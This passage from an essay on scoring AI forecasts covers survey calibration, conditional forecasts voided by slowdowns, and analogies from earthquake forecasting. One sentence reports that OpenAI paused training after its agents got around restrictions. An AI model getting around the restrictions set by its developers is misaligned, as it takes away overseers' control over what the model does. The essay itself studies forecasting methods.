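| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
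| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The largest error was in revenue, partly because the starting figure was too low. The survey gave $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants also expected revenue to only double or triple, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of just $19.2 billion.

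Participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The medians were 60% for computer security, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for AI acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. The product of the three medians is 11.7%, slightly worse than the 12.5% from answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category in April.

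Other definitions changed less visibly, so freezing a question is not enough if someone else controls the measure. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, which can also change. For FrontierMath, the survey's starting score of about 25% came from OpenAI's own tests, but its final score came from Epoch. Epoch's best score for the system OpenAI had tested was 18.7%.

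About 77% of the 906 valid ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than the number of ranges suggests, because there were only seven outcomes and everyone who answered a question faced the same one. A different result for revenue alone could have changed more than a hundred hits or misses.

The sample was also unusual. Participants came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. The survey therefore supports conclusions about this community's short-range forecasts, but not about experts in general.

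It is even weaker evidence about when such machines will arrive. Participants who expected them by 2030 forecast the AI benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected them later (p = 0.39). Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores reveal little about how soon AI will replace workers. To test the long-range disagreement, the survey would have needed questions on which the two groups gave clearly different answers.

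### Forecasts that hold only under a condition

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear about what it was forecasting. Its documentation implied that the forecast dates allowed for political or voluntary slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The project decided that all its forecasts would now assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible".

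A forecast of this kind is conditional. If the condition fails, the forecast is void, neither right nor wrong, like a bet on a match cancelled because of rain. A rival who bet against the forecaster gets her stake back, so her capital stays the same.

Conditional forecasts let someone who understands AI research, but has no special knowledge of what governments will do, make predictions about AI alone. A government deciding whether to slow AI down also needs to know what would happen if it did not. Without a condition, a forecaster who predicts dangerous AI by 2028 would be marked wrong if her warning led the companies to slow down.

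People may disagree about whether the condition has failed, and there are already cases from 2026 to argue about. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a system learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in late September after its agents had got around restrictions.

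On a strict reading, companies that could have continued chose not to, so the condition failed and every August forecast is void. One could also argue that a company can't feasibly train a system it can't contain, so the pauses were part of the technical work and the condition still holds. The phrase "technically feasible" allows both readings. Kokotajlo has not tried to use this ambiguity, but he could blame the pauses if no Automated Coder exists by his median date of November 2027, and claim success if one does.

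The pauses don't excuse every kind of miss, because a pause can delay a milestone but is unlikely to bring it forward. The forecasters' error in November was expecting too little acceleration, so the pauses make it look slightly worse.

Critics could avoid arguing over a short pause by adding the lost time to each forecast date. If the leading company lost two months, a median of November 2027 would become January 2028. This is a small change for Kokotajlo's August forecast, whose 80% range spans more than three years, but it matters for a claim that something will happen in 2027. For longer interruptions, the forecaster should define the condition in numbers, such as "no leading company stops its largest training run for more than 90 days", and name someone else to decide whether it held.

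Even a clear condition can mislead critics if the same thing affects both the condition and the outcome. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, which reaches a milestone by 2028 unless someone intervenes, or on a slow path, which does not. Companies slow down in 80% of the fast cases, because the systems alarm them, but in only 20% of the slow ones. If nobody ever intervened, the milestone would arrive by 2028 half the time. But among the cases where nobody did intervene, the share is

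(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

A forecaster who says 50% is right about what would happen without any intervention, but she will look far too aggressive if critics score only the cases in which no slowdown occurred. She has to say whether her probability is for what would happen without intervention or for the cases in which no slowdown occurs. The 2026 pauses suggest that the two probabilities do differ, since the companies stopped because of what their systems had done.

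A conditional forecast is easier to score if the forecaster also publishes the probability that the condition will hold and the probability of the event if it does not. Suppose she gives a milestone a 50% chance without a slowdown and 20% with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Her overall forecast is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%, which critics can score whether or not the companies slow down.

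### What strict rules cost

A revision rule fixed in advance cannot take account of an insight that nobody foresaw. The CSEP models ran for up to 11 years, mostly with their original parameters, and Bayona and colleagues recommend updating these more often. One of the models for larger earthquakes gave rates more than 4,000 times those its developers had published, which suggests a programming error. In Japan, Schorlemmer and colleagues note, one-year forecasts became meaningless after the great Tohoku earthquake of 2011 because the earthquakes it triggered far outnumbered all others. It would have made no sense to keep using those forecasts just because the rules forbade a change.

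People who have to act on forecasts do not wait to correct them. During the Italian earthquakes of 2016 and 2017, the country's official system forecast too few aftershocks, probably because the seismic network was missing small earthquakes in the first days after the largest ones. Its operators immediately applied a correction, which left the public better off, but a strict test of the original models should ignore it.

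Forecasters can adjust a model's output by judgement and still keep the model testable if they publish both forecasts side by side and let critics score each. Halstead did this in August, when he lowered the AI Futures Model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because he thought it overconfident. If an Automated Coder exists by then, the model's forecast will have been better by a factor of about 1.2 (70/60), the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasts gave to that outcome. If none exists, his will have been better by a factor of about 1.3 (40/30). One such result would prove very little, but if he records an adjustment with every forecast, critics will eventually be able to tell whether his adjustments help.
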